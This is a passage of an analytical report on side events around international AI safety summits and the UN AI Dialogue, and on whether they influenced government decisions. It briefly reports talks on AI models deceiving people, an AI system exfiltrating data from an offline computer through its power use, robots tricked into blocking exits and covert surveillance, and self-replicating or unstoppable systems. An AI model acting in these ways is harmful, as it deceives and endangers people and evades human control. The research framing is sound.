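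The number of signatures on the letter is unclear. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) counts more than 100 civil society organisations, but Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* counts organisations, experts and campaigners together. The letter was a cheap and effective addition to the events. A talk at the British Library could reach a few hundred people, while journalists covering the summit could quote the letter without attending an event.

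### Seoul, 2024

Independent events around the Seoul summit are far less well documented. South Korea's foreign ministry organised the largest parallel meeting, the AI Global Forum, so the forum was part of the main programme. The fringe was probably smaller because the leaders met by video link, which left fewer delegations in the city, and because organisers had only six months after Bletchley to find rooms and money.

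On 20 May 2024, the day before the summit, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that recommended appointing someone to coordinate the work of the AI safety institutes, according to its *AI Safety Summits*. A statement costs much less than a conference, but the hosts had little time to act on this one before the summit began.

### Paris, 2025

Ahead of the Paris summit, the Future of Life Institute began a series of AI Safety Breakfasts in the city in the summer of 2024. The breakfasts were meant to bring experts together and start a discussion in French as well as English. The first guest, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, talked about research priorities and the summits. The second, Charlotte Stix, talked about testing AI models and the possibility of models deceiving people.

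By November the institute had also published recommendations for the French hosts. It had done the same before Bletchley, when its proposals included a draft declaration and agenda. The breakfasts were much smaller than a summit conference, but they took place while French officials were still planning the programme, which was probably a better time to introduce them to the subject.

The first IASEAI conference took place on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. ICT4Peace, which took part, describes an audience from universities, companies, governments and civil society. Many speakers worried that AI was advancing faster than governments could respond, according to *IASEAI '25* (2025), an account by an attendee from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group.

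The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and company leaders. The organisers would have needed to publish it at least a month earlier to have a realistic chance of changing the Paris statement, because the statement had been complete since January. The ten points could still help officials with later work.

Two days later the AI Security Forum, a more technical meeting, took place at the Pavillon Royal on the edge of Paris. *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025), the organisers' account, describes talks on how thieves might steal a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and how an AI system might send data out of a computer with no network connection by varying its power use. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University showed how they had tricked AI-controlled robots into blocking emergency exits and carrying out covert surveillance.

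Speakers at the forum also discussed policy. Yoshua Bengio argued that the EU's code of practice for AI companies was necessary but far from sufficient. Chris Painter of METR discussed how companies could commit in advance to stronger security once their models reached certain capabilities, a problem closely related to the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. The event included five-minute talks, demonstrations and drinks until midnight. The organisers put recordings online and admitted that conversations alone would not make AI secure.

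AI Safety Connect probably held its first meeting in Paris too, though the evidence is limited. Populer places a meeting at the Paris summit but dates it to February 2024, a year too early. The group called its New Delhi meeting the third, and Communications of the ACM called the group's meeting around the UN General Assembly in September 2025 the second. A first meeting in February 2025 would fit this sequence.

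Visitors could attend many other events. An academic network held a two-hour discussion on the future of AI safety institutes, in person and online, on the same Sunday as the security forum, according to NoC Secretariat's *AI Action Summit*. *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of slides by Knott, an academic from New Zealand, also highlights a conference on AI, science and society and an event for the Asia-Pacific region. The gatherings that Alanoca and Okolo name include the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium, which was for people who study how the public can take part in decisions about AI.

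Each organiser of these events had its own guest list, and the dates overlapped, whereas the AI Fringe was a single programme. Specialists could find more demanding discussions there than at a large public festival, but an official with one free afternoon had to know which invitation to accept.

### New Delhi, 2026

AI Safety Connect planned activities for four days of the New Delhi summit. Its founders, Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, had earlier co-founded The Future Society, the organisation behind the Athens Roundtable. Just Security's *Cyrus Hodes* calls AI Safety Connect a "Track 1.5" diplomacy organisation, a term for informal meetings between officials and people outside government.

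The side event started with a closed-door briefing on 17 February, the second day of the summit. Miailhe argued that India faced misinformation, risks to children and job losses from systems already in use, but should not ignore the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The panel wanted testing standards, certification of AI systems and technology to verify that companies followed the rules. CIOL (2026) and Voice&Data (2026) both reported the briefing with direct quotations, so it was evidently closed to the public but not to the press. The two reports share much of their wording and should count as one source.

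The main event took place on 18 February at the Imperial hotel. Speeches and panels filled the morning. In the afternoon, guests could choose between technical research and policy, and they then stayed for dinner. The nine panels had speakers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Amazon Web Services.

Several senior officials came. Dick Schoof, the Dutch prime minister, told the guests that middle powers were "not powerless spectators" because together they made up most of the world economy. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the European AI Office, hoped the summit would discuss how countries' experience could lead to a shared framework. Amitabh Kant, India's former chief G20 negotiator, gave a speech that would have suited the main summit equally well. He talked about farmers, women and students, and argued that AI that did not reach them was not fit for purpose.

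Guests had to register separately for four smaller sessions. In one, the research group SaferAI presented estimates of how much AI could increase the risk from cyberattacks, in numbers policymakers could use. Another was a demonstration fair of tools for testing AI systems, resisting manipulation and protecting children. AI Safety Connect lists 67 attendees for the SaferAI session and 39 for the fair. A third session helped governments decide whether to buy a large language model or build their own.

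The fourth was a workshop on red lines, things that no AI system should ever do or be used for. It built on the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for an international agreement. The aim was to find limits that different countries already accepted and discuss how to turn them into global rules. AI Safety Connect lists nine speakers, including officials from Denmark, Brazil, Japan and Singapore and a member of the European Parliament. Brazil and Japan had also co-chaired the summit's working group on Safe and Trusted AI, so the workshop may have been linked to the official process, though different people may have represented the two countries in each.

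On 19 February the group held a session on the role of companies. The speakers discussed the difficulty the United States faces in asking China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips. They also explained how staff in Washington learn about AI and pass what they learn on to lawmakers. Civil society groups could not enter the summit that day, so the session gave them somewhere useful to go, but many of the most senior visitors must have been with Modi.

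AI Safety Connect had also announced a ministerial-level panel inside the summit for 20 February. The safety panel with Bengio and Josephine Teo was on the same day but had a different title, so the official programme probably included two sessions on severe risk that day. AI Safety Connect could therefore hold long discussions at its own event and use the summit panel to reach ministers.

People interested in AI safety organised and paid for a much smaller event, a mixer held on the same day as the first briefing. About 80 people registered and 30 to 40 came, although the organisers had put another 15 to 20 on a waiting list because the venue was small. A round of introductions became chaotic, so the organisers moved everyone to tables with different subjects, including ways AI could cause a disaster and whether companies should pause development, and the discussion improved. A WhatsApp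 group of about 180 people also formed around the summit, and some members built tools for searching the official timetable.

Other gatherings were about ethics or the needs of poorer countries. Globethics, an ethics foundation, advertised a policy panel at the Taj Mahal hotel on 17 February. Alanoca and Okolo also mention the Global South AI Research Colloquium. According to the Canadian research funder IDRC, a new Global South Network on AI Safety and Evaluation launched in Bharat Mandapam, the summit venue, so its launch was closer to an official side event.

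Protesters also gathered outside the summit to call for a pause in work on superintelligence, though there seem to have been very few of them. Protesters don't need an invitation or a sponsor, but they have no way to follow up with a delegate who walks past.

### Severe risk and present harms

Most of these organisers started from one of two concerns. The AI Security Forum, AI Safety Connect and the mixer were mainly about severe risk, while the People's Panel, the open letter and the participatory symposium focused mainly on present harms, labour and people's rights. IASEAI has both safety and ethics in its name, and the AI Fringe gave some space to each.

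The two groups have sometimes competed for attention. In 2023 the signatories of the open letter thought severe risk had pushed out every other topic. By 2026 the official agenda had little on severe risk. Hodes told guests in New Delhi that the word "safety" kept disappearing from summit titles, and he aimed to put it back.

The change of subject did not satisfy campaigners on present harms. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues at AI Now and other organisations asked whether civil society should attend such summits at all, since it might achieve more by opposing companies at home or contesting new data centres. But in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), they saw an opportunity in India's claim to offer an alternative to American and Chinese AI. They responded with a series of publications on what a public-led alternative might look like.

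Some guests and organisations moved between the two groups. Globethics listed AI Safety Connect's main day among its own events. The Future of Life Institute helped fund a programme with demonstrations on child safety, and in New Delhi one advocate of a pause worried about government surveillance and the concentration of power. Many people in the other group would share these concerns.

Their demands overlap most on enforcement. Members of the People's Panel wanted laws with real consequences for companies that broke them. Deshmukh and colleagues argued that voluntary commitments could create an illusion of progress, and speakers at AI Safety Connect's briefing wanted safety to be more than a voluntary promise. If a government introduced independent inspections of AI companies, it would meet part of what all three asked for.

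Groups that support red lines would still disagree about what the inspectors should look for. The People's Panel discussed red lines, but its examples included increasing inequality, abusing personal data and replacing human contact where people need it. An agreement limited to weapons and loss of control would cover none of these. The shared phrase may help organisers build a coalition, but it could also hide this disagreement until someone has to write the rules.

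### What attendees criticised

The most detailed criticism of the New Delhi events comes from two of the mixer's organisers, who were new to policy. They had objections, but they much preferred AI Safety Connect to the main summit. They found it better organised and its speakers easy to approach, and Stuart Russell's session went into detail about how a machine might learn what people want by observing their behaviour.

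Two people who attended a workshop on red lines for AI found that almost everyone there already agreed, and they wondered what this achieved when the main summit gave safety so little priority. They also thought the proposed limits were too obvious, since few people would argue that AI should be free to kill or to produce images of child abuse. They heard little about less extreme cases, which are harder to decide.

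They also did not hear a clear explanation of how anyone would enforce a red line. Some policymakers and newer researchers could not name the evidence behind their claims about risk. A closed session allowed a more intense discussion, but only a few people could take part.

The two also had trouble finding technical people to talk to, because the event was aimed mainly at policymakers. Their choice of sessions may be part of the reason, since the organisers had planned an afternoon track on technical research. It is hard to serve both audiences in one day. The Paris AI Security Forum had far more technical material, but a diplomat might have struggled to follow a talk on side channels in computer chips.

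A workshop can be useful even when everyone there agrees. Officials from Brazil and Denmark, for example, may learn that they would accept the same limit, even if every researcher present agreed with it years ago. But this workshop's organisers wanted to turn shared limits into global rules, and for that they would eventually need the support of the governments and companies most likely to object. They listed no officials from the United States or China as speakers.

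The organisers' earlier statements answer some of this criticism. Before New Delhi, Miailhe had described AI Safety Connect as "not about a one-day forum" but about lasting channels between policymakers, researchers and companies, according to Electronics Media. On that view, one workshop doesn't have to settle how enforcement would work. People in the same network had also discussed the subject two months earlier, when The Future Society held its private sessions in London on limits that governments could measure and enforce. That meeting had 140 attendees, according to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026).

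But this reply strengthens the criticism. If the same organisations had already spent several hours on enforcement in December, guests in February could reasonably expect to hear the conclusions.

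## How side events reach government decisions

A workshop's conclusions can affect a government only if they reach someone who can use them, which can happen in five main ways. Officials can attend both the side event and the summit, organisers can win a slot in the main programme, experts can brief delegations privately, campaigners can time a statement to reach negotiators, and journalists can report a demand to a wider audience. Organisers usually try several of these at once, so it can be hard to tell which worked.

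### Five routes to a decision

Officials who attend both a side event and the summit can carry an argument from one to the other. This works only if they have some responsibility for the decision and hear the argument before their government settles its position. It doesn't work if a senior guest gives a speech and leaves, or if the person who stays for the discussion has no contact with the negotiators.

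The speakers at the red lines workshop in New Delhi had quite different jobs. AI Safety Connect listed Guilherme Fitzgibbon Alves Pereira, who advises Brazil's foreign ministry on AI, and Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, Denmark's tech ambassador. Diplomats like them can suggest wording to the colleagues who negotiate a declaration. Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, was better placed to change what her institute tests.

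Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, was an even more useful guest at an event around the Dialogue. He explained there that the co-chairs' summary was still to come, according to the Global Network Initiative, so the other guests could speak to one of the two people responsible for it before it was finished. The alliance's official satellite event in New Delhi was less well timed. Representatives of seven governments, including India, Brazil and France, came to it on 17 February, as the Global Network Initiative (2026) reported, but negotiators had already had a nearly final draft of the declaration for a week.

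Organisers with a slot in the main programme do not have to draw officials away from the summit. However, the host has to accept their proposal, and may choose a time and place that few officials can manage. Speakers may also soften their criticism of the government that accepted them. The Ada Lovelace Institute secured a slot in New Delhi on 18 February for a panel on how governments could agree on red lines and enforce them. Governments and experts took part at Bharat Mandapam, the summit venue, according to IT for Change's *Panel Discussion Towards a Multilateral Agreement on Enforcing Red Lines*.

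In a private briefing, officials can admit what they don't know and ask what a sentence would commit them to. The expert giving the briefing needs the delegation's trust and some knowledge of what it is negotiating, because a general warning about AI won't help an official choose between two verbs in a draft. Small delegations have the most to gain, since they may have no AI specialist, but they are less likely to know whom to call. Companies can also brief delegations privately, often with more staff.

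Private briefings are also the hardest route to check. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines report contact with diplomats from over twenty countries. They name several of the governments that took part in their workshops, but do not say what any diplomat did afterwards. This is understandable, because officials who meet privately may not want to be named.

A written statement is easy to produce and can reach every delegation at once, but negotiators can use it only if their text is still open to changes and the statement contains something a government could propose as its own. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) shows how specific campaigners can be. In it, five coalitions of civil society groups asked for the co-chairs' summary of the UN Dialogue to single out six kinds of AI system or practice for a ban or moratorium. They also cited a 2024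 General Assembly resolution so that governments could treat the request as something they had already accepted.

The coalitions competed with many others for officials' attention. People and organisations sent more than 1,500 written submissions before the Dialogue began, according to the ITU (2026). Governments were the only group of respondents to put capacity-building first. A minister might have read the case for prohibitions and agreed with it, but still spent the meeting in Geneva asking for computing power.

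Press coverage can make a demand harder to ignore, but only if it appears before the decision and someone asks a minister for an answer. Fast Company South Africa (2025) covered the launch of the Global Call and reported its demand for binding limits and its deadline, but no government had to respond. Even coverage that appears in time may not change the decision. Delegates in Paris were already discussing the leaked draft of the summit statement on the first morning, according to RUSI, and governments endorsed it unchanged.

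### A test for influence

An organiser has a good case for having influenced a decision if four conditions hold:

- **Timing:** someone made the demand before the government decided.
- **Receipt:** the people who decided, or their advisers, received it.
- **Resemblance:** the resulting text or action resembles the demand.
- **Rival causes:** no other cause explains the result as well.

Knowing when a demand arrived and whether negotiators received it is useful mainly for ruling influence out. A demand that arrives after negotiators have finished can't have changed their text, but many that arrive in time have no effect either. Resemblance between a demand and the final text is stronger evidence when the demand was unusual. A government could have got the idea of calling for safe AI anywhere, but if its text repeats an odd number or a distinctive sentence from a workshop report, it probably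 read the report. The New Delhi declaration's reworking of a sentence from Bletchley is this kind of match.

Ruling out other causes is the hardest part of showing that a side event influenced a government decision, because campaigners, companies and the government's own officials often ask for similar things at the same time. The event may have contributed to a decision that the government would have made anyway. If the evidence can't separate the causes, the event's influence is plausible but unproven.

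The test can also miss real influence. An organiser might persuade a government to defend a sentence that others want to delete, and the published text would then show no change. Drafts and interviews with negotiators could reveal such influence. The result also depends on which decision is examined, since an event may come too late for one declaration but still affect the next.

The table applies the test to the main cases. The first two rows are both expert statements from before Bletchley.

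| Case | Decision | Timing | Receipt | Resemblance | Rival causes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Britain's decision to hold a summit | Probably in time | Yes | Partial | Strong | Plausible contribution |
| Ditchley statement, October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Very late | Probable | Weak | Strong | No influence shown |
| AI Safety Connect session, February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Too late | Yes, by some ministers | Weak | Not needed | No influence |
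| Global Call for AI Red Lines, from September 2025 | Guterres's priorities in July 2026 | In time | Probable | Mainly the phrase | Strong | Plausible for the phrase, unproven for the priority |

### Expert statements before Bletchley

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. Rishi Sunak responded publicly within days, and in early June his government announced the summit.

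The signatories had not asked for a summit, but an international summit on the gravest dangers of AI fits their request to make the risk a global priority. However, Sunak had already heard the warning in person from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who met him the week before the statement came out and then signed it. It is therefore hard to say what the statement added. Officials may already have been planning a summit. Ritchie and colleagues attribute the British response to alarm over ChatGPT, and that alarm would explain both the statement and the summit.

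The statement probably made it easier for Sunak to justify a meeting about such extreme risks. A prime minister who worried about extinction without being able to point to leading scientists who agreed might have looked eccentric. We would need British government papers from that spring to confirm that the statement helped him in this way.

A second statement came much closer to the date of the summit. Scientists from China and Western countries met at Ditchley Park, an English country house, on 18–20 October 2023, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025). They recommended that governments register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and that leading developers spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

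By then the British government had largely fixed the programme, so the three roundtables on severe risk can't be credited to the scientists. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments endorsed twelve days after the Ditchley meeting ended, includes neither a register nor a spending target. Governments did call for more testing and a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but many other people had also called for these.

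The Ditchley scientists did have a direct way into the summit through Yi Zeng, who co-wrote their statement and chaired the Bletchley roundtable on unpredictable advances. Participants there were particularly concerned about open models, which overlaps with the statement, and Zeng may well have raised the point. But that concern was common in 2023, and the roundtable's conclusions went into a published summary rather than the declaration.

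The Future of Life Institute's proposals would make a better test than either statement, because they included a draft declaration. A researcher could look for wording that it shares with successive British drafts. Without the British drafts, a similarity in the final text might only mean that the institute and the government had read the same experts.

The open letter from trade unions and civil society groups came too late to change the guest list at Bletchley. Later hosts let more people in, as the signatories wanted, but France and India had their own reasons for holding larger summits.

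### The misjudgement in Paris

In an article for RUSI about the Paris summit, AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that people who worked on AI safety had expected France, as host, to respect the process that began at Bletchley, even if its priorities were different. He said many of them, "myself included", had underestimated how fast and how far politics was changing.

The consequences were visible in where people met. Participating organisations hurriedly arranged presentations in hotels around the city on new security threats and companies' safety frameworks. The official programme included a discussion of the International AI Safety Report, held in a back room. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European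 Commission, followed with a €200 billion fund.

The quality of a side event's guests is not a reliable sign of its influence, because officials also need governments that want to hear the arguments they bring back. The conferences in Paris attracted officials who could have taken the arguments into the summit, but most governments there wanted to talk about growth.

This is one participant's view, and other organisers may have seen the change coming. The Future of Life Institute had started its breakfasts in Paris the previous summer, which suggests that it did not take French support for granted. Good political judgement might not have saved the statement, because negotiators had finished it before the conferences opened and the new American government was hostile to much of what the organisers wanted. Earlier meetings with French officials might have helped, but organisers who expected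 France to continue the Bletchley process had less reason to arrange them.

### AI Safety Connect inside the New Delhi summit

Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records a session that AI Safety Connect held in the main programme on 20 February 2026. The panellists were Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister, who also spoke on the separate panel with Yoshua Bengio that day; Mathias Cormann, the secretary-general of the OECD; Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister; Sangbu Kim, a vice-president of the World Bank; and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

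Eileen Donahoe, whose firm was one of the sponsors, moderated. She argued that countries other than the United States and China could influence the most extreme risks by pooling resources and using their markets as leverage. She then asked Cormann whether the world needed an international centre to respond to AI incidents.

Cormann thought coordinated transparency and incident reporting were the most important things to build. He pointed to a reporting system for companies, based on a G7 code of conduct, and said that 25 organisations in nine countries had already submitted detailed reports. The next step would be to share information about failures and near misses. Over time this could grow into an incident centre that passes alerts between governments and AI laboratories, without penalties for companies that report problems in good faith.

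He also said that governments and companies should "occasionally" pause to test and audit AI systems, a notable remark from the head of an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies at a summit about growth. Tallinn went further and called for a slowdown. He thought the main danger was the race between leading laboratories to build superintelligence, and he doubted that investors could still do much to restrain the companies.

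The ministers concentrated on how to turn research into rules. Teo described how Singapore set the distance between a departing Airbus A380 and the next aircraft. Officials needed research, tests and simulations, including for tropical storms. Airlines would struggle, she said, if every airport chose a different distance. She wanted governments to develop AI safety standards with the same care and make them compatible. Deo argued that standards and laws have little effect without an agency to enforce them.

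The official session succeeded in reaching decision-makers. Two ministers and the head of the OECD discussed frontier AI there, and all three offered practical suggestions. However, the session came too late to change the New Delhi declaration, whose security section doesn't mention incident reporting or a slowdown.

The one apparent match with the declaration is Cormann's description of an online catalogue of open-source tools for evaluating AI systems, which sounds much like the Trusted AI Commons. Neither the catalogue nor the commons resulted from what people said that evening. The OECD had already opened its catalogue to contributions, and the Indian working group had planned the commons before the summit.

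The session might still have affected later decisions. Singapore was preparing a second edition of its consensus on safety research priorities, and Malaysia expected to bring an AI governance bill to parliament in 2026, but both projects were under way before the panel met. Deo also argued for enforcement himself, so if the Malaysian bill creates a strong agency, AI Safety Connect can claim only that it gave him a platform for the idea.

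The incident centre would be a better case to follow. If the OECD builds one, researchers could check whether its staff had planned it before February 2026 and whether later papers refer to the session. They would still need to be careful about crediting the session, because Donahoe introduced the idea as something others had already proposed.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines want governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call defines red lines as specific prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society run the campaign.

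The organisers give examples of both kinds. Governments might forbid people to use AI for mass surveillance or to let it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. They might also forbid systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without permission, or that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them. The organisers do not endorse any particular red line and want scientists and diplomats to work out the details.

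This openness helped them assemble a broad coalition. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. Connected by Data, which had helped organise the 2023 letter against Bletchley's focus on remote risks, also signed. But the openness also makes the campaign's influence harder to test, because almost any new prohibition will resemble something on a list of possible red lines that runs from nuclear weapons to chatbots that pretend to be human.

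The organisers argue mainly that red lines are the least that rival governments could agree on, since no country benefits from a disaster that crosses borders. They point out that states negotiated treaties on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War, and that inspectors later oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. They suggest a similar division of work for AI, with a treaty, national laws and an international body to verify compliance.

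These precedents suggest that rivals will sign an agreement, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could enforce one on AI red lines. Model weights are harder to control than chemical shells, which inspectors can count and destroy, because someone can copy weights in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention also covers a technology that is easy to hide, and it has never had an inspection body. The organisers say that any red line would have to be verifiable, and much of the job they leave to diplomats is working out how to verify it.

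Within days of launching the campaign at the UN, its organisers had a slot at an official meeting, a side event and press coverage. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the campaign in September 2025 at a high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025). The organisers planned to present it three days later at an AI Safety Connect event at UN headquarters. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a keynote speaker at the AI Safety Connect meeting, supported red lines and said that certain systems "should not be built or deployed", as Communications of the ACM reported.

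The organisers then held six workshops in five countries in six months. They report that the same six concerns came up independently every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. "Independently" is probably too strong, because the workshops were part of the same campaign and people who accept an invitation to discuss AI red lines have often read the same lists. The organisers also count JD Vance among the leaders who support binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris.

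The organisers had hoped governments would endorse some initial red lines at the New Delhi summit. They suggested starting from the companies' Seoul commitments and turning each company's own risk thresholds into shared ones. Ministers had set themselves a similar task in 2024 and had not finished it.

At least three events on red lines took place in New Delhi on 18 February alone. AI Safety Connect held a workshop and the Ada Lovelace Institute held a panel. According to IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South* (2026), more than 40 civil society groups, researchers and others also met for a roundtable at the India International Centre. The Future Society also helped to organise the roundtable, so people worried about severe risk had some contact with those focused on justice for poorer countries. But anyone interested in red lines had to choose between events, and all three came too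 late to influence the declaration, which contains no red lines.

The campaign's best claim to influence came in July, when UN Secretary-General Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities at the opening of the Dialogue in Geneva. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* lists the priorities in order as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Guterres said that AI must never strip people of dignity or entrench discrimination, and that in high-stakes decisions, such as those in courts, hospitals and policing, machines could inform people but humans had to decide.

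The change since the campaign began supports the idea that the campaign had some effect. In September 2025, *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* grouped the UN's work on AI under policy, science and capacity. Ten months later, red lines had their own heading. In between, the campaign promoted the phrase "red lines" at the UN and in several capitals. Guterres or his staff almost certainly knew about the campaign, given where Ressa announced it, though he did not mention it in the speech.

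The content is much less similar. The campaign's examples include weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and systems that nobody can shut down, none of which appear in Guterres's passage on red lines. He discussed child safety and frontier AI in a separate passage on safety, and for frontier AI he asked for common baselines and common ways to evaluate risks. He called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons elsewhere in the speech. He did not ask governments to agree on red lines by the end of the year.

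Guterres also had other sources for each of these points, several of them older than the campaign:

- He had called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the Security Council in December 2024, according to UN Geneva (2024).
- The General Assembly had set the Dialogue's terms of reference in August 2025, the month before the launch, as Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025) reports. The themes that the United Nations drew from them already included human rights and "robust human oversight".
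- In New Delhi in February 2026 he wanted the Geneva meeting to establish guardrails for human agency, oversight and accountability, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*.
- The UN's scientific panel warned in June that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), which gave him a recent reason to discuss frontier systems.

Guterres also reused some of his own material. *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance* (The Statesman, 2026) quotes him in New Delhi saying that shared tests would let safety "travel with technology", and he made the same point in nearly the same words in July. *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (Mishra, 2025) reports that he was already presenting human control over AI as a question of peace and security at the Security Council two days after the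 campaign's launch. Both concerns were long-standing, and in July he gave one of them a new title.

Human rights groups were also using the term "red lines". Three days before the speech, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) asked governments to forbid AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights, such as mass biometric surveillance and predictive policing. Its argument about dignity and human judgement is closer to what Guterres said than most of the Global Call's examples are. The article probably came too late to affect his speech, but the organisation had been promoting red lines since the New Delhi summit. It may have picked up the phrase from the Global Call, or both may have taken it from older discussions, such as the statement on AI red lines that scientists issued in Beijing in March 2024.

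The campaign therefore meets the timing test and probably the receipt test, but it meets the resemblance test only for the phrase "red lines". It very likely helped make that phrase a normal term in UN discussions of AI. The evidence does not show that Guterres got the priority or the content beneath it from the campaign. A draft of the speech with comments, or an interview with the speechwriters, could settle the question.

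Guterres can propose priorities, but member states decide whether to negotiate, so even a clear success with him would not have been a government decision. The organisers had hoped the Dialogue would produce a document with clear and verifiable red lines. People at a side event in Geneva also pressed for red lines, and for duties on developers to keep their systems controllable, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Red lines were not among the four areas where the co-chairs found agreement, which were AI's benefits for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the need for cooperation, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

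The campaign's one smaller institutional result is a subgroup on international red lines within a UNESCO network of civil society groups and academics. The subgroup has spent months refining possible prohibitions, so work on the idea can continue between summits. Its members are not governments, though, and this account comes from the campaign's organisers.

### Lessons from UN climate conferences

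Researchers have studied side events at UN climate conferences for much longer than those at AI summits, and have surveyed and interviewed people about what they got out of them. Governments that belong to the UN climate convention meet every year at the Conference of the Parties (COP). Two of the main studies, Hjerpe and Linnér's *Functions of COP Side-Events in Climate-Change Governance* (2010) and Schroeder and Lovell's *The Role of Non-Nation-State Actors and Side Events in the International Climate Negotiations* (2012), examine what side events contribute to the negotiations and what other purposes they serve.

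This research provides stronger evidence that side events help people exchange information and make contacts than that they change the negotiated text. The difference is partly due to the method. People can usually remember whom they met and whether a talk was useful, but a delegate may not know which of twenty conversations changed their mind, and may not want to admit that any did. Organisers who answer a survey also have a reason to think their event mattered.

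Access to climate side events is unequal. Organisations need accreditation to apply to hold an official one, and applicants compete for a limited number of rooms. Groups from richer countries can more easily pay for two weeks of hotels and send people every year. People who attend many conferences get to know the negotiators better than first-time visitors can.

AI meetings have the same problem. After the Dialogue, the five civil society coalitions complained that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly. They asked the UN to help people from poorer countries obtain visas and to tell speakers about changes at least two weeks ahead. Entry to the New Delhi summit was free, but people coming from abroad still had to pay for flights.

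The findings on contacts probably apply to AI summits better than any findings on influence over negotiations. At a climate conference, governments are still negotiating the text while side events take place, so a delegate can hear an argument at lunchtime and use it in the negotiating room that evening. At AI summits, officials have usually finished most of the text before the summit begins, so a side event has much less left to affect. Even if side events had a modest effect at climate conferences, that would not be good evidence of a similar effect in Paris or New Delhi.

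Climate negotiators also return every year to the same convention, which has a permanent secretariat and meetings between the main conferences. Campaigners who lose an argument can try again with many of the same people. AI summits change hosts every time, so contacts made at side events are easier to lose, although AI Safety Connect's meetings every six months may preserve some of them.

The informality of AI summits makes it easier to influence a text through a single official. A climate text needs the consent of nearly 200 governments, so persuading one delegation rarely changes much. The host of an AI summit has far more control over the first draft, and a well-placed official in the host government could add a subject before anyone else sees it. Organisers who want to affect the texts for Geneva would do better to brief members of the Swiss working groups beforehand than to invite them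 to a reception in summit week.

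## Separate meetings on AI safety outside the summit sequence

Governments can discuss severe risk without waiting for a summit host to schedule it. Between 2024 and 2026 they linked their technical agencies in a permanent network, worked through the UN, published joint statements and called a meeting of their own. Two joint statements and a special summit came within nine weeks of each other in the autumn of 2026.

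Governments are the participants in a separate meeting, which avoids the main weakness of independent side events, where they are guests who may leave after a speech. The organisers choose the subject and can start with governments that already care about it. But other governments can stay away, whereas a minister who attends a general summit to talk about investment may still end up on a safety panel.

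### The network of AI safety institutes

The oldest of these arrangements is the network that ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to form so their AI safety institutes could share information and research on AI systems, according to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*. The institutes met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024, three months before the Paris summit.

The network of AI safety institutes held its second meeting at the Paris summit, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. Australian officials also worked in the summit's trust workstream to improve on the results of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, including the network, the scientific report on AI safety and the companies' commitments. Officials therefore continued some of the earlier work in Paris, even though the closing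 statement contained almost nothing on severe risk.

The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members dropped the word "safety", as the summit hosts and the British institute had done, but they still work on severe risk. In November 2026 the signatories of a new declaration, the Paris Call, planned to use the network's work when testing models for misuse and loss of control.

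A change of summit host affects the institutes less because they have their own staff and budgets, but their authority is limited. Scientists at two institutes can agree on how to measure whether a model helps someone make a weapon, but ministers have to decide how much help is too much. The thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul required this kind of decision, and the institutes' network could only help ministers prepare for it.

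### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

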